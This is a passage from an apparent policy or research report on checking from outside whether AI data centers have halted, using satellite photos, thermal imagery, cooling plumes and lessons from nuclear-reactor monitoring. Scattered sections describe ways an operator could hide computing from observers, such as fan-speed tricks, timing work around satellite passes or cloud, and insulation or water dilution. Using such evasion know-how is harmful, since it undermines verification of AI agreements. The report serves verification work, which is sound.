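The closest thing to a halted site in Epoch AI's catalogue is in Barker, New York. Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* covers two buildings that the developer TeraWulf leases to Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42. In February 2026, TeraWulf said part of the second building was operational and it expected to deliver the rest in March. Epoch AI counted the whole building as operational from March 31, but a drone video it commissioned showed no fan movement on May 8, "suggesting it was not in use".

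Epoch AI nevertheless kept listing the site as operational, at 58 MW. Its entry for July 23 describes both buildings as "still operational according to satellite imagery", but doesn't mention the fans or explain why they weren't turning in May. Perhaps Core42 hadn't installed its chips yet, or the load was so light that the fans ran only in bursts. The building was probably not doing much computing when the drone flew over. If Core42 had deliberately halted its AI work that month, anyone who looked only at the site's listed status would have missed it.

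The drone had an advantage over a satellite because it could film the fan blades from close by for many seconds. An observer checking on a rival country probably couldn't fly a drone there.

Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a December 2025 image of Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, China, in which some of the chillers on two buildings appeared to have snow in their fan openings. Epoch AI inferred that those chillers were off and that others were on, since warm exhaust would have melted the snow.

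Snow can indicate whether chillers were running in the days before a photograph was taken. If a fan opening is full of old snow, the chiller below it probably hasn't blown out much warm air since the snow fell. Snow on every chiller, several days after the last snowfall, would be decent evidence that the site had done little computing since then, including at night. Snow on only a few chillers is weaker evidence, since those could be spares. The method works only in cold places, and an operator could fake the signal by shoveling snow into the openings.

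Epoch AI expected the buildings to finish upgrading by January 3, eleven days after the image, and raised its estimate of the site's IT power from 85 to 169 MW as of that date without waiting for the snow to melt.

The opposite mistake may have happened in Muskogee, Oklahoma. In June 2026, according to the Globaia copy, Epoch AI judged that a building there was not operational, because of the construction around it and the lack of a parking lot, and expected it to start at the end of the year. SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* reports that a drone flight on July 15 found a hall running, although satellite monitoring had shown only small changes. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in making satellites look inadequate. The hall could also have started between June and July, but Epoch AI's estimate was still unchanged in September, about seven weeks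 after the flight. Construction around a building is weak evidence that the computers inside are off.

### Capacity stays put when use falls

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) concludes that optical images are generally better for tracking construction than ongoing activity, because recent images are harder to get than old ones and a finished site changes little on the outside. The study treats estimates from cooling equipment as approximations of capacity, not measurements of energy use, partly because fan speed "cannot be determined". This is compatible with Epoch AI's use of colors, which can show that a fan is turning but not how fast. The study's author had helped analyze images for Epoch AI's catalogue.

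The Federation of American Scientists gives parked cars little weight because they show only that staff are probably on site. Epoch AI uses them alongside the fans at Eagle Mountain, which is reasonable for a new building that had no staff before. Guards and technicians would still come to work after a halt, so a full parking lot would be almost no evidence that AI workloads were still running. An empty lot would be slightly better evidence that they had stopped, unless staff had parked elsewhere.

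Money shouldn't be much of an obstacle for a government. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, which is a lot for a volunteer. At $1,000 each, daily images of Eagle Mountain would cost $365,000 a year, less than 0.01% of the site's estimated cost. Clouds would spoil some images, especially at sites in rainy regions.

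Photographs are much more useful for checking a company's claims about physical things. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that some foundations had not been laid in an image taken less than three weeks before the announcement, and that the steel did not look nearly finished until August. It acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

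An operator who wanted to prove a halt to people watching by satellite could therefore dismantle the cooling plant. Demolition is easy to see from above. According to the Globaia copy, Meta tore down a half-built data center in Temple, Texas, in 2023 to make room for a design better suited to AI. Reinstalling the coolers would also be visible, giving observers some warning of a restart.

But removing some of the coolers wouldn't be enough. If Meta removed two thirds of them, Epoch AI's formula would put Eagle Mountain at about 44 MW, yet by the figures in the table, the remaining third could cool the full load on a 15 °C day. Meta would have to remove nearly all of them, and outsiders would have to be sure that no other cooling was hidden indoors.

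## Heat seen from orbit: a Texas bitcoin mine and the dispute over data center warming

Epoch AI's photographs can show that a fan is turning, but they require daylight and don't show how warm the exhaust is. Thermal infrared sensors measure warmth and also work at night. In December 2025 SatVu, a British company, released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and said it clearly showed which parts of the site were active. The same method might show that a data center has gone idle. A few months later, a dispute began over whether satellites can detect waste heat from data centers at all.

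### How a sensor arrives at a temperature

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a hotter surface gives off more. A square meter radiates εσT⁴ watts over all wavelengths, where T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that compares the surface with a perfect radiator. A perfect radiator at 27 °C (300 K) gives off 459 W/m², and warming it by one degree adds about 6 W/m². To detect that one-degree change, a sensor has to pick up a difference of little more than 1%.

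A satellite measures only part of this radiation, in a band of wavelengths that clear air mostly lets through. The amount that reaches the sensor from a given patch of ground, called the radiance, is

L = τ × [ε B(T) + (1 − ε) L_sky] + L_air.

B(T) is what a perfect radiator at the surface's temperature would emit in that band. A real surface emits a fraction ε of that and reflects some of the sky's radiation, L_sky. The air transmits a fraction τ of the total and adds its own radiation, L_air. To recover the temperature, an analyst subtracts L_air, divides by τ, subtracts the reflected sky radiation, divides by ε and finds the temperature that matches the remaining B(T). Most of these corrections depend on estimates of the humidity and the surface material.

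Assuming the wrong emissivity can cause a large error in a temperature estimate. Suppose a concrete roof with an emissivity of 0.95 and a bare metal duct with an emissivity of 0.3 are both at 27 °C, under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −23 °C. An analyst who treats both as perfect radiators will get about 25 °C for the roof and −5 °C for the duct. Cooling plants contain a lot of metal, although most paints raise its emissivity close to that of concrete.

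Emissivity errors matter less when an analyst compares a site with its own past, because the same surface produces much the same error each time. *HeatMat* (2026) compared simulated surface temperatures in a district of Detroit with an image from Landsat, a series of US government satellites. The warm and cool areas had a similar pattern, but the absolute temperatures didn't match. The paper attributed the mismatch to the Landsat image's lack of corrections for the atmosphere and emissivity. Even at the same site, rain, dust or new paint can change a surface's emissivity between two images. An operator could also cover warm casings in shiny foil, though covering the fan openings would block the cooling.

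Sunlight is a bigger problem. At midday it can deliver about 1,000 W to each square meter of a flat roof, so a dark roof may be tens of degrees hotter than the air even with nothing running underneath. Concrete then releases stored heat for hours after sunset, so the best time to look for heat from machines is just before dawn.

Wind can make a steady load look like a falling one. Suppose 50 W/m² of heat leaks through a roof. If the roof loses 10 W/m² for each degree above its surroundings on a still night, the leak warms it by 5 degrees. In a breeze the loss might be 25 W/m² per degree, and the same leak would warm the roof by only 2 degrees. Clouds block the measurement, because a thermal sensor above them measures their temperature instead of the roof's.

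Clear air is nearly transparent to these sensors, so they detect very little of the hot exhaust above a chiller. They measure heat from the coils, fan guards and casings that the exhaust has warmed.

### Pixels of 3.5 meters and 100 meters

SatVu's image has a ground resolution of 3.5 m, compared with 100 m for Landsat's thermal sensor, so more than 800 SatVu pixels fit inside one Landsat pixel. Each pixel records roughly the average of everything in it, so a small hot object doesn't stand out in a large pixel.

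Researchers at Arizona State University measured exhaust air 8 to 14 °C warmer than its surroundings at data centers in Mesa and Chandler, according to HotHardware's *Forget Climate Change*. If a site's cooling equipment covered 2,000 m² and its surfaces were 10 °C warmer than the ground around it, the equipment would fill about 160 pixels in a SatVu image, most of them showing close to the full 10 degrees. If all of it fell inside one Landsat pixel, that pixel would be 2 °C warmer than its neighbors. On a grid of 500 m squares, which some climate researchers use, the difference would be 0.08 °C.

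Even 3.5 m pixels are too coarse to separate small fans. Each pixel covers several one-meter fans and the metal between them, so a dozen warm fans and a dozen idle ones in the same row may appear as a single lukewarm strip.

Landsat can still pick out a large building. In a poster published by HAQAST, a NASA applied-science program, Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway used Landsat 8 images from January to June 2022 to show that the QTS Atlanta 1 data center was warmer than the structures around it. They took this as a sign of excess heat from the facility, but a large dark roof could also cause the difference, and one picture covering five months cannot show which is responsible. Detecting a halt depends on changes over time, which they left to future work.

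Their poster also describes VIIRS Nightfire, a much more mature heat-monitoring project at the Colorado School of Mines. It uses infrared images taken at night to follow more than 20,000 sites, including gas flares, and estimates the temperature, size and radiant heat of each source. Its record for a gas export plant in Freeport, Texas, covers ten years. Flares suit this method because they are so hot. By the T⁴ rule, a perfect radiator at 1,800 K gives off about 1,300 times as much heat per square meter as one at 300 K. The method is unlikely to transfer to data centers, because a busy chiller is only a few percent warmer than its surroundings on the kelvin scale.

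### What SatVu showed at Rockdale

SatVu (2025) describes distinct heat signatures across the mine's rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. It says these show "which parts of the facility are active and which remain dormant", and which substations and cooling systems are under load. This is plausible because a chiller that is removing heat should be warmer than one that has been off all night.

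However, SatVu published no temperatures with this claim and did not name the mine, say when it took the image, or specify which chillers and substations it considered dormant. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (2025) points to the Riot Platforms mine, which uses about 700 MW. The article says the image most likely dates from 2023, because SatVu's HotSat-1 satellite failed that December. SatVu had advertised "near-real-time activity", but the picture was probably at least two years old when the company released it.

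SatVu offered no electricity records to support its labels, and Space.com repeated them without an outside check. A chiller at Rockdale could be cool and look dormant because it is a spare, because its hall is unfinished, or because the owner has paused the machines for a few hours, since Texas miners can earn money by cutting their load when power is scarce. Only the last case involves machines that were running and then stopped.

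Those pauses would make Rockdale a good place to test the method. If SatVu photographed the mine at full load and again during a pause, on nights with similar weather, it could compare the images with the meter readings for the same minutes. A dozen pairs would show how large a drop in load the sensor can detect and how often an analyst misreads the images. No such comparison accompanied the Rockdale image.

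The transformers may be more informative than the chillers. A transformer converts a small share of the power passing through it into heat, and the heat from its windings rises with the square of the current. When the example site goes from typical AI work to idling, its draw falls from roughly 100 MW to roughly 35 MW, which cuts the winding heat to about 12% of its earlier level. But the iron core keeps producing a little heat for as long as the transformer is connected, and the oil in the tank takes hours to cool.

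An operator could also make the heat readings misleading by sending the same current through half as many transformers. Each transformer still in use would produce four times as much winding heat, while the others cooled. An analyst would need to look at the whole substation, and even then some of the heat might come from supplying other customers.

Rockdale also shows that heat is poor evidence of the type of computing a site does. Bitcoin miners use chips designed for one repetitive calculation, which are useless for training a language model. But the mine draws as much power as a very large AI site, so it gives off as much heat. If an AI company converted a building to mining or other heavy computing, a thermal image could look the same before and after.

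### Claims about opening dates, and a second satellite

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) offers investors a way to check when a new data center starts running. One image covers 16 km², enough for a whole campus, and SatVu says its images often show chillers and substations warming days or weeks before a public announcement. The company also says that its monitoring works "24/7, regardless of weather", but a thermal camera cannot measure a roof through thick cloud.

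Detecting a start is easier than detecting a halt. Before a data center opens, its cooling equipment is close to air temperature, so any lasting warmth is a sign that it has started running. After a halt that leaves the machines idling, the equipment still removes a quarter to a half as much heat as before, so the analyst has to distinguish warm equipment from less warm equipment on days with different weather.

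SatVu's replacement satellite, HotSat-2, has since imaged energy sites. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* covers the set of images that SatVu released on May 7, 2026, none of which showed a data center. According to the company, the images showed a Cuban refinery processing domestic crude oil, reduced operation at the Jamnagar refinery in India during disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, and continuous production at the Gorgon gas export project in Australia.

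Jamnagar is the most relevant case because it involves a known site doing less than usual. If SatVu's reading is correct, the case is evidence that a commercial thermal satellite can detect a partial slowdown. But refineries have furnaces and pipes at hundreds of degrees, so shutting down one unit removes a very hot object from the thermal image, while data center cooling operates within a few tens of degrees of the outdoor air. SatVu also knew about the disruption at Hormuz beforehand, so this wasn't a blind test.

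### A steady temperature can hide a falling load

A thermal image measures temperature, but the heat removed also depends on the airflow, as with the dry coolers at Eagle Mountain. Suppose a busy site warms the air passing through its coolers by 12 °C, and then its load falls to a third. If the fans keep the same speed, the temperature rise falls to 4 °C, and a good thermal image should show the difference. If the controls slow the fans so that the airflow also falls to a third, the air still warms by 12 °C. The coils stay almost as hot as before, and an analyst could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

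The same relationship allows an operator to make a busy site look idle. On a cool night, the site may need only a third of its full airflow. By running every fan at full speed, the operator could cut the temperature rise from 12 °C to about 4 °C without stopping any computers. A satellite would then show cooler equipment, although a meter might record the much higher fan power.

Color photographs don't solve this because they rarely show how fast a fan is spinning. The method is more reliable when a site is supposed to be completely off. With no heat to remove, the cooling equipment should settle at the temperature of similar unheated metal nearby, regardless of fan speed. A chiller that stays 10 degrees warmer just before dawn would need an explanation.

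### The claim that data centers warm the land by 2 °C

SatVu has few images to compare, while public satellites have decades of free records. In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026) used 20 years of those records to look for warming around data centers. If they were right, a site's heat would be large enough to detect without buying high-resolution images.

They took surface temperatures from MODIS, a NASA satellite instrument, on a reconstructed grid of 500 m squares. From a database of more than 11,000 data centers, they kept 8,472 outside dense urban areas, to reduce the influence of factories, roads and home heating. After removing seasonal effects and outliers, they had 6,733 data points. For each site they calculated

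change = temperature in a given month − average temperature of the preceding k months,

and lined the results up by the month in which each data center opened.

With k set at 60 months, the average change was +2.07 °C, and individual sites ranged from +0.3 to +9.1 °C. Values of k from one to ten years gave averages between 2.03 and 2.12 °C. The warming also seemed to spread, averaging 1 °C as far as 4.5 km from a site, with some remaining at 10 km. Marinoni and colleagues calculated that up to 343 million people lived within reach of the warming.

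Paddison (2026), in *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centers*, reported the figures for CNN within days and noted that the study had not yet been peer-reviewed. She wrote that the researchers also filtered out global warming trends.

The main weakness is that Marinoni and colleagues compared each site with its own past and describe no control sites. Replacing a field with a large building and a parking lot can change the surface temperature whether or not the building contains servers. David Smeulders, a professor of energy technology at Eindhoven University of Technology, told IO+ in *AI data centers as a source of local warming* (2026) that the study looked scientifically robust, but that it was unclear whether the warming came from the computing or from the loss of vegetation over such large areas.

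*Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026) is more critical. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry. He points out that most of the study's "AI hyperscalers" are smaller facilities of around 10 to 20 MW that predate the AI boom. Their operators would have increased the load gradually, so waste heat can't explain an abrupt jump in temperature. He argues that concrete roofs and parking lots alone could produce the reported warming.

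Roofs don't explain the timing, though. Builders usually finish the roof months before a data center opens, so warming from construction should begin earlier too. Marinoni and colleagues found sudden warming that coincided with the opening, which fits neither a gradual increase in computing nor a building that was already there. Even the smallest change at any site was an increase, which is also strange, because across thousands of sites ordinary weather should have made some months cooler than the preceding average. Both oddities suggest that data processing produced part of the effect.

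### The study near Tokyo

Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Environmental Research Letters*. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) summarizes the work for the journal's publisher. Jing used 13 years of thermal satellite images to study 12 data centers that opened between 2011 and 2025 in Japan's largest hub, near Tokyo. Jing compared them with control sites and analyzed day and night separately, which addresses the two most obvious problems with the earlier study.

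By day, the ground became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler after a data center opened, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when heat from the servers should be easiest to detect, the change directly over the buildings was negligible. Across the whole cluster, several kilometers wide, nights warmed by less than 0.3 °C.

HeadTopics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, an article openly hostile to campaigners against data centers, says that the daytime cooling finding comes from Landsat measurements at one main site, where the construction and operating periods were clearly separate. That site had no statistically significant warming in the deepest part of the night. The cluster warmed by about 0.20 °C, mostly earlier in the night. Jing attributed this warming mainly to developed surfaces releasing heat absorbed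 during the day.

Jing also tested sites in dry and continental climates. Night warming appeared there during construction, before anyone had installed servers, and was similar to the warming around warehouses. That is strong evidence against waste heat as the main cause.

The study's best evidence comes from one building in one climate, and a site built on a parking lot instead of a field might not have cooled at all. Where the study found no significant warming, the servers may still have added some that was too small to detect in the data. Jing's employer also appears to be a developer, so an independent replication would be welcome. Still, a dozen sites with controls provide better evidence of whether the heat came from computers than thousands of sites without controls.

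### Spreading 100 megawatts over the ground

A simple calculation also supports Jing's position. The table shows the heat from a site divided by the area it would have to warm. It includes a 15 MW site because Judge says most of the data centers in the Cambridge-led study are roughly that size.

| Area that receives the heat | From 100 MW (W/m²) | From 15 MW (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 km², a large building or small campus | 1,000 | 150 |
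| One square of the 500 m grid | 400 | 60 |
| Circle of 4.5 km radius | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Circle of 10 km radius | 0.3 | 0.05 |

Even if all the heat went into the ground, and the ground lost 10 W/m² for each degree of warming, 100 MW would warm the 10 km circle by about 0.03 °C. The 1 °C of warming that Marinoni and colleagues reported for the 4.5 km circle would take about 640 MW, more than 40 times the heat from a 15 MW site. Jing also calculated that such regional warming would need 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release. Dozens of data centers close together would reduce the shortfall, but that can't explain a similar effect at isolated sites.

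The result is very different directly over the building, where a load of 1,000 W/m² is as strong as the midday sun and continues all night. If that heat escaped through the roof, the roof would be about 100 degrees hotter than its surroundings by the same rule. Jing found no clear night warming over the main building, so almost all its heat must have left with the air or water vapor from the cooling system. The cooling equipment is therefore a much better place than the roof to look for signs of a halt.

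People at ground level can measure some of that warm air. The Arizona State University team attached fast-response thermometers to vehicles and drove around the two data centers from June to October. HotHardware reports that the air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average, with peaks of about 2 °C, and that the warming extended about half a kilometer. This is consistent with Jing's finding that air warms by less than 1 °C within a few hundred meters of concentrated vents in dry climates. Someone allowed to drive around a site could check whether the difference shrinks after a halt, though idle equipment might still produce a third of it.

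### What would change when a site closes

If roofs and lost vegetation caused the warming that Marinoni and colleagues found, it would remain after the computers stopped, because the building would still absorb sunlight. An analyst who expected a halt to cool the area by 2 °C would wrongly conclude that the computers were still running.

If waste heat caused the warming, the warming should fade soon after the load falls. A well-documented shutdown would be a better test of the dispute than the opening of another site, because the computers would stop while the roofs and parking lots stayed the same. Researchers would still need control sites to remove the effects of weather.

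Jing's results suggest that a closure is unlikely to be detectable at the scale of a neighborhood. Even if servers caused all 0.20 °C of the cluster's night warming, and all 12 sites contributed equally, closing one would cool the area by less than 0.02 °C. A difference in humidity or wind between two nights could easily hide that.

A building's temperature relative to its surroundings is also weak evidence on its own. The Atlanta data center was warmer than its surroundings, while the main site near Tokyo became cooler during the day after it opened. Anyone who assumed that warm buildings were running and cool ones had stopped could have concluded that the Tokyo site was closed while it was still running.

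High-resolution images of the cooling plant are more likely to show whether a data center has stopped running AI workloads, especially if the owner claims to have cut the power. If the site is only idling, the observer would need earlier images of the same equipment at known loads. Without them, it would be hard to tell a drop in load from a change in fan speed.

### How many images are enough

The earlier example of a site that secretly works for six hours in every 24 has a general form. If the site works for a fraction d of the time, each random image misses the work with probability 1 − d. For n independent images the probabilities multiply, so

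chance that all n images miss the work = (1 − d)ⁿ.

To have at least a 95% chance of catching the operator, an observer needs at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − d) images, where d is the chance that any one image catches the operator. When d is small, this is roughly 3 ÷ d.

| Share of time the site works | Images needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| One half | 5 |
| One quarter | 11 |
| One tenth | 29 |
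| One hundredth | 299 |

A single Landsat satellite passes over a site every 16 days, or about 23 times a year. If cloud spoils half the images, the observer needs a year to collect the 11 images required for a site that works a quarter of the time. Sensors also miss some working sites on clear nights. If an image taken while the site is working shows that it is working with probability p, the formula becomes (1 − pd)ⁿ. With p at one half, the observer needs 23 usable images instead of 11, which would take about two years.

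The formula fails if the images are not independent, for example when an operator runs the machines only between predictable satellite passes. Landsat passes are easy to avoid because the satellites cross a given place at about the same solar time. An operator could also run the machines only under cloud, so that every usable image shows a quiet site.

Images taken close together add little information. Suppose a site is busy for one full day in every four, chosen at random. Ten images taken on ten randomly chosen days would have about a 6% chance of missing all the work, while ten taken on a single random day would have a 75% chance, because they would all show the site in the same state. Taking more images also doesn't help when the method itself can't detect the work. For example, if fast fans keep a busy site's equipment cool, later images will probably be as misleading as the first.

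Dependence between images can also help the observer. The switched-off site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run banned by the draft treaty in just under three hours. If it did this once in a 30-day month and needed three hours of power, the observer would need about 718 images taken at random times for a 95% chance of catching it. With one image every three hours, 240 would be certain to catch it. No single low-orbit satellite can pass over the site that often, so the observer would need many satellites, and clear skies for all of them.

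More images also bring more false alarms. At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, 29 images of a site that is off have a 25% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 299 have a 95% chance. The observer could require two warm images before raising an alarm, but then an operator who ran the machines only once would probably go undetected.

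## Cooling plumes: lessons from nuclear reactors and power stations

Some cooling towers give off white plumes that an ordinary satellite camera can photograph. Analysts have used these plumes for decades to judge whether nuclear reactors are running, and climate researchers use them to estimate how much electricity power stations generate. People in both fields have checked their readings against other records, so there is some evidence of how often the presence or absence of a plume leads to a wrong conclusion.

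### When a cooling tower makes a cloud

In a wet cooling tower, warm water drips through packing while air rises past it, and some of the water evaporates, which absorbs heat. Zhang and von Hippel (2000) calculate in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* that warming a kilogram of air by 10 °C absorbs 10 kJ, and keeping the air saturated with water as it warms absorbs another 28 kJ. A wet tower therefore removes nearly four times as much heat as a dry one with the same airflow.

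Water vapor is invisible. The cloud consists of droplets, which form when moist air from the tower mixes with colder air. Suppose the tower's air leaves saturated at 25 °C, with 23 g of water in each cubic meter, and the outdoor air is at 8 °C and 70% humidity, with about 6 g. An equal mixture of the two is at 16.5 °C and contains about 14.4 g, but air at that temperature can hold only about 14.0 g as vapor. The rest condenses. The cloud lasts until outdoor air has diluted the tower's air by a factor of

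(T_tower − T_outdoor) ÷ (T_clear − T_outdoor),

where T_clear is the temperature at which the mixture can hold all its water as vapor. In this example T_clear is just under 15 °C, and the factor is about 2.5.

On a desert afternoon at 35 °C and 20% humidity, air might leave the tower saturated at 28 °C, cooler than the air outside. Mixing with the outside air warms and dries it, and an equal mixture of the two contains only about half the water vapor it could hold. The tower can therefore run at full capacity without a visible plume, so a missing plume on a hot, dry day is almost no evidence that a site has stopped.

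Even when there is a plume, its length is a poor guide to the amount of heat. In Zhang and von Hippel's calculations for a large Russian tower on a 20 °C day, weather alone changed the length up to 25-fold. At 80% humidity, the plume was 50 m long in the turbulent air of a sunny afternoon and 500 m long in the still air after a clear night. At 50% humidity, the lengths were 20 m and 200 m.

An operator can also get rid of the plume. Zhang and von Hippel estimate that reducing the humidity of the outgoing air by about 10% would be enough, and that mixing in outdoor air inside the tower would achieve this. Unless the outdoor air is very dry, mixing greatly reduces the tower's cooling capacity. A data center with spare towers, or one running at partial load, might still have enough cooling.

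### Data centers with and without plumes

Of the sites mentioned earlier from Epoch AI's catalogue, Google's in Omaha has wet cooling towers and can make a plume. Meta's Eagle Mountain uses dry coolers, OpenAI's Abilene uses air-cooled chillers, and Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin uses air-cooled condensers. These three systems add no water to the air, so they make no plume in any weather or at any load.

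A data center with "closed-loop cooling" may still produce a plume. The term usually means that the same coolant keeps circulating past the chips. The loop still has to release its heat outdoors through a dry cooler or a wet tower, and only the wet tower can make a plume.

Cooling type can be hard to identify from above. *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning* (2021) describes a model that sorted power stations by cooling type with a mean accuracy of 87.5%. It did worst, at 70%, on mechanical-draft towers, which use fans to move the air and are the kind used at Omaha. The 70% is a rough figure because the data included only 22 power stations with these towers. Dry coolers don't produce plumes, so an observer who mistakes one for a wet tower could see no plume all winter and wrongly conclude that the site had closed.

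### Checking on declared shutdowns from orbit

Several nuclear powers had announced that they no longer made plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons, and a treaty with inspections was years away. Zhang and von Hippel asked whether commercial satellites could confirm that known plants had shut down, a problem much like verifying a declared AI halt.

The first commercial satellite with one-meter pixels, IKONOS, had been in orbit only since September 1999, so for most sites the study relied on declassified American spy photographs of similar quality from about 1970. It also used Landsat-5 thermal images with 120 m pixels and assessed two newer thermal sensors with pixels of 60 and 90 m.

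A photograph from September 1971 shows 14 cooling towers that probably served two plutonium-production reactors at Seversk in Siberia. Vapor is visible in some of the tower tops, which are each about 30 m across. Zhang and von Hippel concluded that images with one-meter resolution could show a plume at the mouth of a large natural-draft tower (a tall chimney that needs no fans) in almost any weather.

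Data centers have smaller openings. Each Seversk tower could remove 200–250 MW of heat through an opening of roughly 700 m². The Google building in Omaha has a similar cooling capacity, but its 14 fan openings total only about 330 m². They should still be large enough to inspect, since each is five or six pixels across in a one-meter image.

Zhang and von Hippel thought commercial satellites would have difficulty confirming a shutdown of Israel's Dimona reactor. It produces about 70 MW of heat, and its fan-driven tower might leave no plume in the dry desert air. At Pakistan's Khushab reactor, which has a similar tower, they could barely make out vapor over some of the vents in February 2000.

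Zhang and von Hippel could account for the weather better at Lanzhou, China, where a plant had once enriched uranium for weapons. An image taken on February 5, 2000, shows no vapor above the plant's 16 tower cells, and they concluded that the plant wasn't operating. A coal-fired plant in the same image does have vapor plumes, so the air that morning evidently allowed plumes to form, which makes the missing plume much stronger evidence. An observer checking a data center could likewise look for a working tower nearby.

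Lanzhou was a gaseous-diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. Like data centers, such plants turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, typically drew about 1,000 MW. In *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites*, Bernstein (2001) examined old Landsat-5 images of Portsmouth, some of which Zhang and von Hippel also used. The roofs were clearly hot in March 1994. They were fainter in February 1991, probably because of wind, but vapor from the cooling towers was visible that day.

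Heat was much less useful for centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium with about a tenth of the electricity. A Landsat-5 image of one in the Netherlands had no convincing heat signal, and the analysts couldn't tell whether the plant was off or just too cool to detect.

Plants that discharge warm water into a river can hide their heat by diluting the water. According to Zhang and von Hippel's figures, carrying away 1,000 MW takes 16 m³ of water a second if the water warms by 15 °C. Diluting that water 75-fold would reduce the warming to 0.2 °C, the limit of the best civilian thermal sensor they considered. A 100 MW data center would need a river flow of only about 120 m³ a second to reduce the warming to that limit.

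### Twenty years of watching Yongbyon

North Korea's Yongbyon complex has an older plutonium-producing reactor, rated at 5 MW of electricity, and a newer light-water reactor. In April 2005, North Korean officials told an American visitor that they were about to shut down the older one. Arms Control Wonk's *Yongbyon Shut Down* (2005) pointed readers to the cooling tower in two satellite images as physical evidence. According to The Japan Times' *Mystery surrounds shutdown*, vapor was rising from the tower on January 7 but not on April 7.

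Two images three months apart are weak evidence, especially since plumes form more readily in January, which is much colder than April. But the missing plume matched what North Korea had said, and South Korea's government also believed the reactor had stopped. A US official suggested that the reactor might have had mechanical trouble, or that North Korea was bluffing. The Institute for Science and International Security's *September 11, 2005 satellite photos showing the 5MWe reactor at Yongbyon* shows the plume again, which the institute took as a sign that the reactor had restarted.

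North Korea destroyed the cooling tower of its 5 MWe reactor in 2008 under an international agreement. 38 North's *More Evidence That North Korea Has Restarted Its 5 MWe Reactor* (2013) reports that workers finished a replacement cooling system in the summer of 2013, with a buried pipe to carry hot water to the river. Anyone watching only for a plume at the old tower would have missed the restart. Similarly, the demolition of a data center's coolers would be weak evidence after a few years that it was still shut down, unless observers also looked for new equipment.

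Analysts have since relied on warm water entering the river and steam from the turbine building as signs that the reactor is running. In *ISIS Response to South Korean Foreign Minister’s Comments on Yongbyon*, the Institute for Science and International Security suggested that the reactor had stopped in 2014 because both signs were missing from images taken on August 27, September 29 and October 3. The two signs don't always appear together. In *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2018), 38 North judged from steam and melted river ice that the reactor was probably running, although no water discharge was visible. The analysts couldn't rule out that North Korea had extended the pipe to hide the discharge.

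The newer reactor recently stopped and restarted. In *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site*, Burkhard and Bridges (2025) saw water flowing out on August 8, 2025, and not again until November 13. The flow then stopped again and was consistently visible from November 24. The International Atomic Energy Agency also said the reactor had run until early August and had probably been off since. This agreement is reassuring but not independent proof, because the agency also depends on satellite images, having had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009.

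### Thermal images of the same reactors

*Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies' Beyond Parallel project in Washington, is a more systematic test. It compared 29 Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024 with other reports about whether the reactors were running. It found no false positives (strong heat when the reactors were off), but it did find false negatives.

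False negatives are the more serious error when someone is trying to confirm a halt. Beyond Parallel names 16 months in which at least one reactor was operating, and the heat was strong in only eight of them. If half the images of a running reactor look cold, one cold image at most doubles the odds that it is off. The lack of false positives is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because Beyond Parallel describes only three interruptions. A method that wrongly showed strong heat in half of all interruptions would get all three right about one time in eight.

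Sharper images may do better. In a Stanford University experiment, analysts and students combined images from SatVu's HotSat-1 with ordinary satellite photographs and public information. Stanford HAI's event notice *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) lists among the results confirmation that a dormant North Korean reactor was "now likely operational". It doesn't name the reactor or give an error rate.

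SatVu's *Use case* (2024) describes a sequence of HotSat-1 images of Yongbyon from the same period, though it doesn't mention Stanford. The October 28, 2023 image showed little heat. By November 23, both reactors were warm and warm water was flowing from a pumping station, and the December 6 image was similar. The sequence is more convincing than SatVu's single picture of the Rockdale bitcoin mine because it shows a change at a known site, and other analysts also reported more activity. But these analysts already suspected a reactor startup, so it wasn't a blind test.

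Since then, the older reactor's building has become harder to read. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon*, by the satellite analyst Bruce Songhak Chung, reports that the building's surface was between −5 and −6 °C on December 21, 2025, while the river was close to freezing. On January 22, 2026, the building was as cold as the forest across the river. Melted snow and ice along the bank indicated that the reactors were still running. Chung thinks North Korea insulated the walls and roof during a renovation in 2025, but he can't tell whether it did so to save energy or to hide heat from satellites.

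The key observation is that the building showed no sign of the reactor inside. Being colder than a partly unfrozen river isn't strange in itself when the air is below zero. Insulation can't reduce the total heat a reactor gives off, so most of the heat must have left through the cooling water, much as a data center's heat leaves through its cooling equipment rather than its roof.

### Measuring power stations by their plumes

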